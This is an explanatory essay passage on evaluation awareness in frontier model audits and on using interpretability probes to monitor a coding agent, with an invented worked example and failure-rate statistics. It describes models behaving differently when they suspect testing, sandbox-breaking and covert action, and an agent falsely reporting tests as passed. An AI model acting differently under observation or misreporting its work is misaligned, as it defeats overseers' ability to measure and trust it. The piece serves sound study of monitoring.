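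Anthropic scored the readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

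The objection matters because awareness of being tested could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. If all of it occurred in the 57% without a high awareness score, the rate in those transcripts is about 1.8%, and the audit makes the model look safer than it is. If all of it occurred in the other 43%, perhaps because the model thought nothing was real, the rate in transcripts without a high score is zero. Anthropic could narrow this down with steering, as it had already run experiments on Mythos 5 that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

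None of these readouts seems to determine the overall risk rating on its own. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of behavioural evidence, namely incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic drew on training monitoring, internal transcripts and external testing as well as interpretability, and acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

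Anthropic also carries its argument over from one model to the next and reports only what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, the model's greater ability to act covertly weakened some of the supporting claims, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi considers this format practical given how often new models appear, but worries that Anthropic will dismiss each small change until the argument has lost its support. Any inherited claim about a failure rate has a simple version of this problem, because none of the labelled cases behind it came from the new checkpoint.

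Google's probes for Gemini support a narrower claim. They detect whether a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, which people can judge by reading the prompt, without establishing what Gemini believes.

### An invented case from start to finish

In this invented example, a company uses a coding agent that ends each session with a report, and an engineer checks every report. The company wants to skip this check when neither of two probes flags the session. A deception probe runs on the activations from the final report, and a test-awareness probe runs on the activations from the whole session. The company includes the second probe because an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave unusually well, and including those sessions would make the failure rate look too low.

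The property is reporting that a test passed when, according to the logs, it failed or never ran. The domain starts as all English coding sessions in the company's repositories. The thresholds flag 1% of ordinary sessions for deception and 4% for test awareness.

| Check | Invented result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Error on repositories left out of training | The deception probe misses 40 of 200 false reports. The awareness probe flags 4 of those 40, which leaves 36 quiet. | The readouts do not determine the property, so the claim must be about a rate. |
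| Comparison with text | A language model reading the same sessions misses 35 of the 200, including 28 that the deception probe also misses. A classifier that sees only a session's format detects staged tests almost as well as the awareness probe. | The company cannot claim that either probe reveals something the text hides. |
| Removing the deception direction | On tasks that tempt the agent to lie, false reports go from 31% to 30%. | The probe can serve as an alarm, but the company has no evidence that editing its direction prevents false reports. |
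| Steering away from test awareness | False reports in staged tests rise from 2% to 5%. | Staged tests cannot supply the failure rate, so the company must sample real sessions. |
| Longer sessions | Above 100,000 tokens, the deception probe misses 55% of false reports. | The domain now excludes these sessions. |
| Changed weights | In the quantized version that the company deploys, the deception probe flags 3% of ordinary sessions. | The company resets the threshold, and the claim names this version. |
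| Search for missing causes | In 24 of the 36 quiet false reports, the agent relied on an old test result that a tool had stored. | The company switches off the stored results and restricts the domain to sessions without them. |

The deception probe missed so many false reports because the agent wasn't lying when it made them. It had mistaken old, stored results for current ones.

The two detectors in the second row missed 28 of the same cases. If they had missed cases independently, they would have shared only 7 misses. Running the language model as well would therefore help much less than you would expect from its own miss rate.

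With these changes in place, the company draws a new random sample of 3,160 real sessions, with no more than one from any task, and checks every report against the logs. At least one probe raises an alarm in 160 sessions, and 11 of those contain a false report. The other 3,000 sessions are quiet, and one of them contains a false report. The limit for one failure is 4.7/3,000, or about 0.16%. The claim that survives is:

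With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.16% of sessions in which neither probe fires end in a false test report. This bound applies to the quantized checkpoint at its deployed settings, in English coding sessions of up to 100,000 tokens in the company's repositories, with stored test results switched off.

This is the weak kind of claim, and it doesn't establish what the agent believes. It is still useful, because engineers who checked only the 5% of sessions with an alarm would have found 11 of the 12 false reports in the sample. The company accepts the remaining risk for its website but not for its payment system, where engineers continue to check every report. When the company later fine-tunes the agent, it has no labelled quiet sessions from the new checkpoint, so engineers go back to checking every website report until a new sample supports a limit.
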